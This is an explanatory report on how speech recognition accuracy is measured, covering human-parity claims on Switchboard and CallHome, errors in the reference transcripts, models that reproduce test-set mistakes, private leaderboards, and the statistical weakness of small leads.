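The 4% error rate for Switchboard became the best-known human figure, but it has the weakest source. Court reporters and temporary staff had transcribed the calls. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words by listening repeatedly to both speakers, examining the waveform and voting on difficult passages. They found an average error rate of 4%. Lippmann cites only "A. Martin, 1996. Personal communication" for the figure, with no published data. Researchers kept using it for twenty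 years, and IBM used about 4% as the human level in its 2015 forecast. By then, researchers were competing on a test set from 2000, which the figure predates.

### Microsoft's experiment

Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recorded speech to a large commercial vendor for transcription every week. In 2016 Xiong and colleagues added the 2000 test set to one week's batch to find out how well professionals transcribe in their ordinary work. They didn't tell the transcribers that part of the batch was a test. One transcriber typed each segment from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected mistakes.

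The human transcribers heard the same short segments that the machine received, one side of the call at a time. This made the speakers easier to tell apart but removed the other half of the conversation. The machine had a small advantage because it also had a numerical summary of each voice, based on the speaker's whole side of the call.

The human transcribers had an advantage in the scoring. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), a follow-up paper by two members of the team, reports that the team used trial and error to remove formatting differences between the human transcripts and the reference, and describes this as in effect "cheating" in the transcribers' favor.

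The transcribers had word error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. The system made about 20 fewer errors in 21,400 words on Switchboard and 65 fewer in 21,600 words on CallHome, and Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically significant difference with the tests that NIST uses. "Parity" is therefore a fair word for the result, and fairer than the original paper's statement that the system "edges past the human benchmark".

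Xiong and colleagues argued that no single number can represent human accuracy on telephone speech, since people made almost twice as many errors on CallHome as on Switchboard. They also noted that the machine was now more accurate than many of the transcripts it was trained on, most of which were made with a fast, cheap method. *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) had compared such methods. On telephone calls from a 2003 evaluation, two quick transcripts disagreed on 9.6% of words, while careful transcripts disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5%.

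### IBM's experiment

Saon and colleagues at IBM thought a human error rate of 5.9% looked high compared with the older figure of 4%, so they asked Appen, IBM's transcription supplier, to measure human accuracy again on the same recordings. This time the transcribers knew about the experiment. Appen picked three native speakers of American English with good records and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Each worked alone, and a fourth, senior transcriber then checked all three versions.

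The first pass took 12 to 14 times the length of the audio, and the check took up to twice its length. For the 3.7 hours of speech in the test set, that means 44 to 52 hours of work for each transcriber and another six or seven for each check.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Appen 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
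| Appen 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM defined human-level performance as the error rates of the best transcriber whose work was checked, which were 5.1% and 6.8% on the two tests. By that standard, neither company's machine had reached parity on either test. IBM (2017) announced its 5.5% error rate as an industry record and in the same statement put human parity at 5.1%, "lower than what anyone has yet achieved". IBM had just lost the record to a rival and so had a reason to dispute the rival's milestone, but its own system also fell short of the new standard.

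The two tests support different conclusions about whether machines match human transcribers. On Switchboard, the answer depends on the transcriber. IBM's system made fewer errors than two of the three transcribers before their work was checked, and fewer than one of them afterwards. On CallHome, every transcriber beat both machines by a wide margin, with or without the check. To match the best transcriber, IBM's system would have needed to make 34% fewer errors on CallHome, but only 7% fewer on Switchboard. Saon and colleagues called parity attainable on Switchboard and "a distant dream" on CallHome.

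### Why the human figure moved

The use of a second listener to check transcripts explains little of the difference between the Microsoft and IBM experiments. Microsoft's vendor also used a second listener, and in IBM's experiment the check removed only 1% to 10% of a transcriber's errors. Choosing the best of three transcribers after seeing the scores lowered IBM's reported error rate somewhat. The three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome.

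Context probably mattered more, at least on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo say that Appen's transcribers could hear the entire conversation, and think this may account for much of their lower error rate. Friends and relatives use names and expressions that a stranger can only work out after listening for a while, and a transcriber who hears only isolated fragments has less chance to do so.

The difference comes mainly from words that the transcribers left out. Microsoft's vendor omitted 6.5% of the words on CallHome, which is nearly as high as the total error rate of IBM's best transcriber. Most were small words. The vendor omitted "I", "and", "it", "is" and "the" 272 times in total, while the best Appen transcriber omitted them 82 times. Those five words account for 0.9 of the 4.5 percentage points between the two CallHome scores. A professional paid to produce readable text quickly may well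 skip a stuttered "I, I, I", and Xiong and colleagues suggested that productivity demands, or a reluctance to write down uncertain words, could explain the omissions.

*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, a later comparison of commercial services, shows the same pattern more clearly. It scored four human services and several machines on the Switchboard test, using a corrected reference transcript. Its table includes precision, which is the share of words in a transcript that are correct and does not count omitted words.

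| Transcriber | WER | Precision | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 2021 research system | 2.3% | 98.1% | – |
| TranscribeMe, "verbatim" (human) | 4.3% | 97.5% | $2.75 |
| Microsoft Azure (machine) | 4.5% | 96.4% | $0.03 |
| Rev (human) | 4.8% | 97.3% | $1.25 |
| Google (machine) | 6.4% | 95.3% | $0.07 |
| cielo24 (human) | 11.7% | 97.2% | $2.00 |
| TranscribeMe, "first draft" (human) | 13.0% | 97.3% | $0.79 |

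One company's two products differ threefold in WER but hardly at all in precision. The transcribers of the cheap first drafts seem to have heard the words about as well as the others, but they wrote down fewer of them. Part of the gap in WER may come from the scoring, because the first drafts and cielo24's transcripts did not label the speakers and the scorers had to merge the two sides of each call. Even so, a machine with a WER of 6% would be better or worse than human on this test depending on which service the experimenters had bought.

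Stolcke and Droppo accepted that IBM had tried much more thoroughly to find the limits of human accuracy. They added that more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss their disagreements, would no doubt do even better, so any stopping point is a choice about how much effort to put in.

### Later claims of parity

Microsoft adopted the stricter figure, the 5.1% WER of IBM's best transcriber. In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported that the company's new system had matched it on Switchboard. Like Appen's transcribers, the system could use the preceding conversation to predict the next words, but in one test this lowered the WER only from 6.8% to 6.7%. The paper gives no result for CallHome, where IBM had found the large gap, and leaves that test to future work.

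Microsoft's announcement listed the remaining challenges as noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech, and speaking styles and languages with little training data. It also distinguished transcribing words from understanding their meaning.

*Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, the journal version of the 2016 paper whose title began "Achieving Human Parity", appeared later in 2017 and made a weaker claim based on the same numbers. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues described 5.9% as a human error rate for "commercial bulk transcription". They concluded that machines were "approximating human parity", given enough training data of the same kind as the test data.

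In *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020) claimed to have surpassed human performance with a system that transcribes while the person is still talking. It had a word error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard. The abstract gives a delay of one second, but the detailed results show that 5.0% required an average delay of about 1.8 seconds, and that the error rate at one second was 5.5%.

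The engineering result is impressive, since earlier live systems had done much worse on Switchboard than systems that could wait for the end of a sentence. The "super-human" label is less well supported. Nguyen and colleagues set the human error rate at 5.5% by averaging Microsoft's 5.9% and IBM's 5.1%. The system's error rate is 0.1 points lower than IBM's figure, a difference of about 20 words. The same averaging gives a human error rate of about 9% on CallHome, where their best system scored 10.1% even without the time limit.

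The case that machines can match human transcribers became much stronger in 2021, when Tüske and colleagues reached word error rates of 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Their system beat IBM's best human transcriber on Switchboard and equaled it on CallHome, four years after the "distant dream" remark. In the comparison with commercial services, the same system then had an error rate of 2.3% on the corrected Switchboard transcripts, with 47% fewer errors than the best human service. It was also the only machine in that comparison with higher precision than the human transcribers.

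That comparison was slightly uneven. IBM's research system received audio already cut into utterances, while the people and the commercial services had whole recordings, and most of the test speakers appear in the IBM system's training data. But the linguist who corrected the reference could consult the four human transcripts and none of the machine ones, which would tend to favor the people. The IBM system's 47% lead over the commercial services is large enough that it very probably transcribed these particular calls better than they did.

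### Whether equal error rates mean equal errors

Xiong and colleagues broke down the errors from the 2016 experiment as a share of the words spoken:

| Error | Switchboard, people | Switchboard, machine | CallHome, people | CallHome, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Missing word | 2.7% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Extra word | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

On CallHome, the human transcribers most often erred by leaving a word out, while the machine most often wrote a different word. These rates imply that about 5% of the words in the human transcripts were wrong, compared with 8% in the machine's. The words in the human transcripts were therefore more reliable for readers, although the two versions had nearly the same WER.

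Stolcke and Droppo emphasized the similarities between people and the machine. Speakers who were hard for the machine were usually hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. The machine's error rates on Switchboard varied slightly less from speaker to speaker, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, against 3.4 for people.

The exceptions to that evenness were two CallHome recordings in which a second person spoke on the same end of the line. The machine's WER for those second speakers was 37.5% and 64.7%, because the system treated each side of the call as one speaker and had adapted to the main voice. Stolcke and Droppo excluded these two cases when they compared the spread on CallHome, which is reasonable for studying typical speech. But the cases are among the paper's most informative results about dependability, because an ordinary event at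 home made the output nearly useless for one person while barely affecting the average.

The machine and the people also had similar frequent errors, mostly on short words such as "a", "and" and "is". But the machine wrote an acknowledgment such as "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation such as "uh" 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the people did so 4 and 5 times. The two sound similar, but "uh" signals that the speaker wants to continue and "uh-huh" invites the other person to go on, and people rarely confuse signals with opposite meanings. Xiong and colleagues suspected that inconsistent training transcripts were partly to blame. Microsoft's August 2017 system included a penalty for writing too many acknowledgments, which lowered its word error rate from 5.2% to 5.1%.

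Stolcke and Droppo set up a game at a 2017 speech conference in New Orleans to find out whether people could recognize a machine's mistakes. For each utterance, visitors saw the reference transcript alongside a human and a machine version, and guessed which version was human. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly different from chance.

The result is a little surprising because most players had some background in speech processing, but the game was a weak test. The audio playback did not work, so players could not judge whether a mistake was a natural mishearing. They also saw only single utterances, so they could not notice a habit such as dropping small words throughout a conversation.

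Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, looked for such habits in the same transcripts. They could not reproduce Microsoft's error rates exactly, because the original papers did not describe the text cleaning in enough detail. With their own cleaning, the error rates were 7.0% for people and 6.9% for the machine on Switchboard, and 14.0% and 12.9% on CallHome. The standard tests still showed no significant difference in overall error, although a simpler test that counted which version was better on each utterance favored the machine.

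The kinds of error did differ. The machine left out 31% fewer words than the people on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome, and it substituted more. Mansfield and colleagues also sorted the words into three categories:

- Function words, such as "the" and "of", produced the most errors in total because they are so common. The machine omitted fewer of them.
- Content words carry most of the meaning. On CallHome the machine was 80% more likely than the people to misrecognize one and about three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said.
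- Conversational words include "uh", "uh-huh" and "well". People missed 8% of them on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome. The machine missed far fewer but misrecognized more.

At equal WER, the human transcripts of family calls captured the content better than the machine transcripts did, though they recorded every sound less faithfully. Mansfield and colleagues also questioned the earlier finding that people and machines make the same frequent errors. The words at the top of both error lists are the most common words in English, so any transcriber would make many of their mistakes on them.

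Their last measure was surprisal, which is higher the less likely a word is in its context:

H(w) = −log₂ p(w | context)

Mansfield and colleagues used a language model to estimate how probable the spoken words were, compared with the words that a transcriber wrote instead. A positive difference means that the transcriber's words were more predictable. For substitutions, the average difference was 0.38 for the machine and 0.23 for the people, so a typical wrong word was about 1.3 times as probable as the right one for the machine and about 1.2 times for a person. Both tended to replace odd phrases with ordinary ones, the machine slightly more. Such errors can be hard to catch in proofreading because the sentence still reads well. The difference between people and machine is small, though, and Mansfield and colleagues noted that their language model resembled the one inside the recognizer.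 That similarity could have produced the difference.

### Human baselines in 2025 and 2026

Newer measurements of human transcribers are scarce, and older ones are still cited. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reviews Microsoft's experiment and an earlier comparison with crowdsourced transcripts of read speech. It concludes that human error "can be as low as 5.8%" for both read and spontaneous speech, and notes that other studies have used this figure as a benchmark. But IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on the spontaneous speech in Switchboard, and the listeners in Lippmann's survey had rates between about 1% and 3% on read news, so 5.8% is an easy benchmark for a machine transcribing audiobooks.

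*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (July 2026) compares an automated transcription system with people on 600 clips from US religious stations, about nine hours of audio. The system's WER against the human transcripts was 5.14%. A second person independently transcribed 100 of the clips, and the two human versions differed by 2.57%.

The paper calls this gap modest, but it is a factor of two, and the machine's true disadvantage may be larger. Two human transcripts differ wherever either person made a mistake. If each person errs on a share h of the words, the machine errs on a share m, and their errors rarely coincide, then

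2h = 2.57% and h + m = 5.14%

which gives about 1.3% for a person and 3.9% for the machine, or three machine errors for each human one. This is only a rough estimate. The 100 clips may have been easier than the rest, and some disagreements will be matters of spelling or of speech that nobody could make out. It also describes one system built to process a large archive, which may not be among the best of 2026. Still, it shows an automated system well short of human agreement nine years after a machine first equaled IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard.

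The two results are consistent, because each compares a particular machine with a particular transcription process on particular recordings. Microsoft's 2016 system matched a commercial vendor's weekly output on 40 telephone conversations, and this result would have been useful to anyone buying that service for similar calls. It gave little information about other recordings, or about how accurately a careful person could transcribe the same ones.

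Stolcke and Droppo point out that the people on a call share knowledge that a transcriber lacks. Mansfield and colleagues cite evidence that listeners use words like "uh", which transcribers often fail to write down. They suggest that a machine may need to transcribe better than people do before it can hold a conversation as well as they can. People expect a voice assistant to understand them as well as a friend on the phone would, but none of these experiments measured how well the people on the calls understood each other.

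## Audits of the test recordings and transcripts

Once a system gets 95 words in 100 right, faults in the test can matter as much as faults in the system. The reference transcript may contain mistakes, so a system loses points for writing what the speaker said, which hides real progress. Some test speakers may also appear in the training data, which makes the test too easy. Developers may have fitted a system to the test, so that it produces the expected text even where that text is wrong. Both problems can improve the score without improving the system for users.

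### Familiar speakers and familiar texts

In the 2017 paper that disputed Microsoft's claim of parity, Saon and colleagues described speaker overlap as the biggest problem with the Switchboard test. Of its 40 speakers, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. A network can learn how those speakers talk, which helps it on the test but not when a customer uses it to transcribe people who aren't in that data.

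Both of IBM's record-setting systems made more errors on other recordings, including the less-used test sets, than on Switchboard:

| Recordings | IBM 2017 | IBM 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 test set | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| CallHome, 2000 test set | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| 2001 evaluation (three parts) | – | 4.6%, 5.5%, 9.0% |
| 2002 evaluation | 8.3% | – |
| 2003 evaluation | 8.0% | 7.2%, 5.9% (two parts) |
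| 2004 evaluation | 7.7% | – |
| 2004 development set | 7.1% | – |

Saon and colleagues considered the 2017 average over all six sets, about 8%, more realistic than 5.5%. The difference is 0.16 of a nine. They did not measure how much of that difference came from familiar voices, and some of the other sets may simply be harder. CallHome differs in style from the training data, which had 15 hours of CallHome speech out of nearly 2,000.

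Punctuation also caused part of the gap. Some reference transcripts had "T. V." and others had "T V". When IBM removed the periods, its WER on the 2004 development set fell from 8.0% to 7.1%.

The 2003 recordings give a rough check on the rate of progress. If their two parts are the same size, IBM's WER on them fell from 8.0% to about 6.6% in four years, a reduction of 18%, compared with 22% on Switchboard. Tüske and colleagues included the 2001 and 2003 recordings to check for the effects of tuning on the 2000 test set. As in IBM's 2017 check, Switchboard results seem to have overstated accuracy much more than they overstated the recent rate of improvement.

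Test texts can also leak into training when a recognizer includes a large language model that was previously trained on written text. The audiobooks in LibriSpeech, for example, are readings of old books that are free online. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a public collection of training text, for those books and found copies containing the transcripts of 6,873 of the 11,126 utterances (62%) in LibriSpeech's development and test sets. A model trained on a novel might fill in a mumbled word from memory. However, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, note that researchers have found such leaks to have a relatively small effect on WER.

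### Rescoring Switchboard

The speech company Mod9 supplied the corrected Switchboard transcripts used in the 2022 comparison of human and commercial services. It had hired a linguist to check the originals against the audio. Arlo Faria and three colleagues then rescored several systems in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, changing the scoring rules one at a time. The word error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.39% to 2.30% without any change to the transcripts it had produced.

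| Scoring | IBM 2021 | Microsoft Azure | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference, NIST's 2004 word rules | 4.39% | 7.95% | 8.05% | 10.86% |
| Corrected reference | 2.72% | 6.08% | 5.65% | 8.65% |
| Also excuse variant forms, hesitations and acknowledgments | 2.37% | 4.54% | 5.08% | 7.55% |
| Also ignore small timing differences | 2.30% | 4.50% | 5.01% | 6.42% |

The corrected reference accounts for 1.67 points, or 80%, of the 2.09-point fall in the error rate of IBM's system, but only half of the fall for Google's. IBM's total gain is 0.28 of a nine, about as much as its systems had gained on Switchboard from 2015 to 2021. Earlier systems would also have scored better under the new rules, so the 2.3% figure cannot be used to extend the older series.

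Most of the corrections did not involve misheard words. A script that came with the test set had expanded every contraction in the reference, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said. The linguist listened to each case and wrote down the form the speaker used. Faria and colleagues also fixed real mistakes, but they give no separate score for those, so the 1.67 points do not measure how often the original transcribers misheard.

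The scoring changes helped some companies more than others. Google's service never writes "uh-huh", and NIST's rules count each missing one as an error. When the researchers made such acknowledgments optional, Google's WER fell from 8.41% to 7.55%. That change is debatable, since "uh-huh" can be the answer to a question. The timing change is easier to defend. NIST's software matches words to utterances by their time stamps, so it can mark correct words as wrong when the time stamps are slightly off. Scoring each recording as one long segment avoided this problem and lowered Google's WER by 1.1 percentage points.

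Faria and colleagues write that even commercial systems can have word error rates below 5%. Only Microsoft's system did so on whole recordings, which is how a customer would submit them. Amazon's had an error rate of 5.01% on whole recordings and 4.29% when the researchers first cut the audio into utterances.

### The limit set by reference errors

Suppose that 3% of the words in a reference transcript are wrong. A perfect transcriber, who writes exactly what the speakers said, will disagree with the reference on those words and get a WER of about 3%. More generally, if a system gets a share m of the words wrong, a share e of the reference is wrong, and the two kinds of error rarely fall on the same word, then

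measured WER ≈ m + (1 − c) × e

where c is the share of reference errors that the system reproduces. For a system that always follows the audio, c is zero and the measured WER cannot fall below e. With e at 3% the scale ends at −log10(0.03), or 1.5 nines.

| True WER | True nines | Measured WER | Measured nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 13% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 4% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
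| 0 | no limit | 3% | 1.5 |

Suppose each tenfold cut in this table took ten years. Progress on the measured scores would appear to slow from 20 years per nine in the first decade to 90 years per nine in the second, although the true pace had not changed. A flattening curve close to the limit is therefore no evidence that later nines take longer.

Something like this probably happened on Switchboard. The corrected reference lowered every system's WER by a similar amount, between 1.7 and 2.4 points, regardless of the system's accuracy. Subtracting 1.7 points from IBM's scores of 5.5% in 2017 and 4.3% in 2021 leaves 3.8% and 2.6%, or about 24 years per nine instead of 37. The estimate is rough because nobody rescored the 2017 system, but it is close to the 22 years per nine on CallHome over the same period.

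The limit on what a test can measure depends on how carefully people transcribed its recordings. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) gives estimated human error rates of 1.3% to 6.3% for English broadcasts, interviews and meetings, and 6.1% to 9.5% for Chinese. A test whose reference transcripts had the English error rates would stop measuring progress somewhere between 1.2 and 1.9 nines. Benchmark makers often check their transcripts more than once, though, so their error rates may be lower.

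Two of the public collections used in current rankings had some of the less accurate reference transcripts. When Artificial Analysis corrected its references in February 2026, the average system's WER fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli, the European Parliament recordings, and by 5.6 on Earnings22, the earnings calls. One VoxPopuli transcript had "third counties" where the speaker had said "third countries". The WER of OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 fell by 5.1 and 6.4 points, so errors in the old references had raised its WER more than most systems'. Google's Chirp 2 was the only system to get worse on either set, by 1.4 points on VoxPopuli. That could happen if a system had learned the mistakes in the original transcripts, although Artificial Analysis gives no cause.

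Correcting a reference lowers the limit by an unknown amount. The best systems scored 1.7% and 1.8% on the cleaned VoxPopuli, and some of those errors may still be mistakes in the reference. Artificial Analysis describes the cleaned transcripts as a best effort and was still using the first version late in 2026. The firm also made choices when correcting them, such as keeping repeated words like "the the" but removing fragments like "evac-" before "evacuate".

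### Systems that reproduce the expected mistakes

A system can also lower its WER by reproducing errors in the reference, which the formula represents as a c above zero. Its score improves although its transcripts are no better. If it copies 30% of the errors in a reference that is 3% wrong, its WER falls by 0.9 percentage points. To score below 3% on that reference, it would have to copy some of the errors.

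In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume tested 11 open models for benchmark optimization, which means scoring higher by learning patterns specific to a test set instead of by transcribing better. Hume stands to gain from doubts about public benchmarks because it has its own private benchmark of speech under real conditions, but it published its code, and the tests are easy to follow.

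To find mistakes in the VoxPopuli references, the researchers ran four models with good phonetic accuracy and flagged every place where all four disagreed with the reference in the same way. This produced 1,113 suspected errors, about 3% of the words, in 745 clips, or 40% of the total. Human annotators had also marked 93% of these suspected errors. The researchers then counted how often each of the 11 models wrote the reference's erroneous version. They judged each of the four models used for flagging only on errors that the other three had flagged.

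The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the errors. The other five models, all with a WER of 6.5% or above, reproduced at most 9%.

One clip opens with a speaker saying "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference begins at "Mr President". The same six models also left out "Thank you". *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a companion article by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, gives a more worrying example from a budget debate. The speaker mentions "more than one thousand six hundred" amendments, but the reference has "more than 1". Four models also wrote "1" or "one", an error that would matter to anyone relying on the transcript.

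In the next test, the researchers silenced a number in a correctly transcribed clip, along with every other mention of it, and checked whether the model still wrote it. On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models recovered 30% to 40% of the missing numbers. Models can sometimes guess a number from context, so the researchers also looked at VoxPopuli numbers that were hard to predict from the surrounding words. If the models were only guessing from the text, the recovery rate should have fallen for these numbers. It rose from 27% to 36% for Cohere's model and from 14% to 24% for NVIDIA's Canary, though the hard group had only 62 numbers.

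Cohere and Canary were also the only models that recovered significantly more numbers from real VoxPopuli recordings than from the cloned voice of a new Parliament speaker reading the same sentences. The silenced numbers are therefore good evidence against these two models and much weaker evidence against the others.

The last test used spellings that sound identical. VoxPopuli has "Mr" where LibriSpeech has "Mister", and some LibriSpeech transcripts have "any one" where others have "anyone". For each pair, the researchers calculated how often a model produced each spelling where the transcript had it, and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always uses the same spelling scores zero, and one that picks at random scores no more than 50%. Six of the 11 models were significantly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", some near 90%, and eight were above 50% on "any one" and "anyone".

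Spelling is weaker evidence of fitting, because an old novel and a parliamentary debate also differ in wording, and a model could reasonably choose a spelling to suit the style. The models that switched spellings also differ slightly from those that copied reference errors. Microsoft's Phi-4 copied errors but never wrote "Mister", so at least one of the six models that switched seldom copied errors.

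### New recordings and altered audio

If the models had merely learned the way people speak in the European Parliament, they should behave the same way on any debate there. Lebryk and colleagues collected Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended, and tested the models on errors in the new transcripts. They also altered the original recordings and the models themselves. The figures are shares of reference errors reproduced:

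| Model | VoxPopuli | New Parliament recordings | VoxPopuli, with other speech added | VoxPopuli, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Canary-Qwen (NVIDIA) | 23% | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| Granite Speech (IBM) | 21% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Higgs Audio (Boson AI) | 21% | 17% | 3% | – |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | 19% | 19% | 5% | 20% |
| Parakeet v2 (NVIDIA) | 18% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
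| Qwen3-ASR (Alibaba) | 9% | 9% | 4% | – |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 10% | 4% | – |
| Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | 4% | 13% | 3% | – |
| Kimi-Audio (Moonshot AI) | 3% | 14% | 4% | – |
| Whisper Large v3 (OpenAI) | 2% | 7% | 2% | – |

Whisper, Kimi-Audio, Voxtral and Moonshine showed little sign of fitting to VoxPopuli's errors, and Qwen3-ASR showed only mild signs. On the original clips, these five models copied 5% of the errors on average, while the other six copied 22%. On the new recordings, the averages were 11% and 15%, so most of the difference disappeared.

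Phi-4 did not improve at all on the new recordings, and four of the five models that rarely copied VoxPopuli's errors seemed to copy more of the new ones. The figures for the new recordings are hard to interpret because the two sets contain different sentences and different mistakes, and some of the errors flagged in the new transcripts may not be errors.

Comparisons that keep the words the same avoid this problem. The researchers had synthetic voices read the corrected VoxPopuli sentences. When the voice imitated a speaker from the test set, models tended to copy errors much as they did on the original recordings. With a generic voice, the copying rates of Cohere, Canary, Parakeet and Granite fell below 2%. Both kinds of voice were synthetic, so any extra clarity of synthetic speech over recordings from a debating chamber can't explain the difference.

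The surrounding audio also affected how much the models copied errors. When the researchers added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip, five of the six models mostly stopped copying its errors, but Granite did not. Adding VoxPopuli audio to imitations of the new Parliament speakers raised copying by 4 to 10 percentage points in the same five models, compared with adding other speech of the same length.

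These models could still recognize the words they left out. IBM's Granite omitted the opening thanks from every transcript in a group of clips where the speaker said them. When the researchers cut the audio down to the opening, Granite transcribed the thanks 67% of the time, and when they asked it to translate the full clip into Spanish, 39% of the translations included them. Phi-4 also omitted the thanks from every full-clip transcript, but included them in 83% of its transcripts of the opening and 61% of its translations.

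For the steering experiment, the researchers made two versions of each of 22 new Parliament clips, one with five seconds of VoxPopuli speech added and the other with five seconds of audiobook speech. They compared the network's internal activity during the original part of the clip, where both versions had the same audio. The average difference gave a direction that represents "this sounds like VoxPopuli". Removing that direction from one layer eliminated 82% to 92% of the copying in Cohere, Canary and Parakeet. Adding it while the models processed generic voices raised copying from about 1% to between 5% and 11%. Random directions had no such effect.

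When Lebryk and colleagues used steering to remove the direction, WER rose against the original VoxPopuli references but fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones. These results cover only the clips with flagged errors, and the panel of models supplied the corrections. Still, a developer who chose between the steered and unsteered versions by their VoxPopuli scores would have picked the less accurate one.

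The method failed on Phi-4, and on Higgs it either did nothing or ruined the output. Adding ordinary speech changed both models, so they probably use similar cues in a way that this simple edit cannot remove.

These results don't prove that any company trained on the test recordings. A model could also have learned from VoxPopuli's public training set to leave out "Thank you" whenever the audio sounds like the Parliament. In Hugging Face's version, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set. Familiar voices were not the cause, though, because the six models copied 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the rest. Lebryk and colleagues point out that most of the heavy copiers had trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR had trained on 40 million. A small public collection may have more influence on a model trained on less speech, but companies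 disclose too little about their data to check this.

The practical harm is probably limited, because models copy reference errors mostly when the audio resembles the benchmark. Customers get a model that transcribes about as well as it would have anyway, with a score that makes it look better. They would notice the difference mainly when comparing products. At the measured copying rates, VoxPopuli's reference errors gave Cohere's model an advantage of roughly 0.8 points over Whisper on that collection. Cohere's lead there was at least 0.7 points, so copied mistakes could account for all of it.

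### Private tests and the evidence for a ranking

In May 2026, Hugging Face added private recordings to the Open ASR Leaderboard (*Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). Two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied about 30 hours of scripted and conversational English with American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. Developers submit a model, and the leaderboard's staff run it on recordings the developers never see. The site publishes averages for groups such as conversational speech or non-American accents, but no score for any single collection, so that developers cannot target one supplier's data.

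In the comments, Wei Chu, a researcher at the speech company Olewave, objected that both suppliers also sell training data to speech recognition companies. A customer could have an advantage on similar recordings without seeing the test. Hugging Face had asked the suppliers not to give the test recordings to clients, and used two suppliers so that an advantage on one supplier's recordings would count for less. It agreed with Chu that caution was necessary and said this was why it left the private recordings out of the default average, so the ranking most visitors see still depends on public collections.

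Keeping test recordings private also prevents outsiders from comparing the transcripts with the audio, which is how they found the mistakes in VoxPopuli and Switchboard. Users therefore have to trust that the reference transcripts for the new recordings are accurate. Hugging Face says it built tools to find mismatches between the audio and the transcripts.

After the August study, the leaderboard also gained a "Benchmark fitting" tab, which shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's reference errors and how often it switches spelling to suit a collection. Buyers can use it to discount suspicious scores. But the test scripts are public, so developers could train a model to pass these checks while it still fits the benchmark in other ways. Lebryk and colleagues recommend building new test sets from later recordings or different speakers, because a random sample of the same collection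 has the same quirks as the training data.

Even with clean data, a small lead may mean little. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers who call a model "state of the art" should show more than the best average. For the Open ASR Leaderboard, Oh compared the top 20 models of October 2025 in pairs, using their scores on eight collections, and asked three things of the model with the better average:

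- Did it win on more than 60% of the collections?
- Was its lead more than negligible compared with how much the lead varied between collections?
- Would it stay ahead if one collection were left out?

In 46% of the 190 pairs, the better model failed at least one test. A standard significance test found a difference in only 9% of pairs. That test is strict because it treats each collection as a single observation, however many thousands of words it contains, and eight observations are rarely enough to establish a difference. Oh accepts that an engineer may reasonably choose the model with the best average, but objects to presenting that average as proof that the model is better in general.

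The first and second models in Oh's comparison were 0.11 percentage points apart. A model that copied 30% of VoxPopuli's reference errors would have a measured word error rate about 0.9 points lower on that collection than a model that copied none. When the leaderboard averaged eight collections, that difference would also have lowered the model's average by 0.11 points.

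## Tests by accent, dialect and age

An average over many recordings also hides how much a system's accuracy varies between speakers. Suppose that 90% of the words in a test come from speakers for whom a system has a WER of 3%, and the other 10% come from speakers for whom it has a WER of 23%. The published score is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%

although nobody in the test has an error rate of 5%. Here is what happens to the average when the system improves for one group or the other:

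| Change | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 23% | 5.00% |
| Halve the larger group's errors | 1.5% | 23% | 3.65% |
| Halve the smaller group's errors | 3% | 11.5% | 3.85% |
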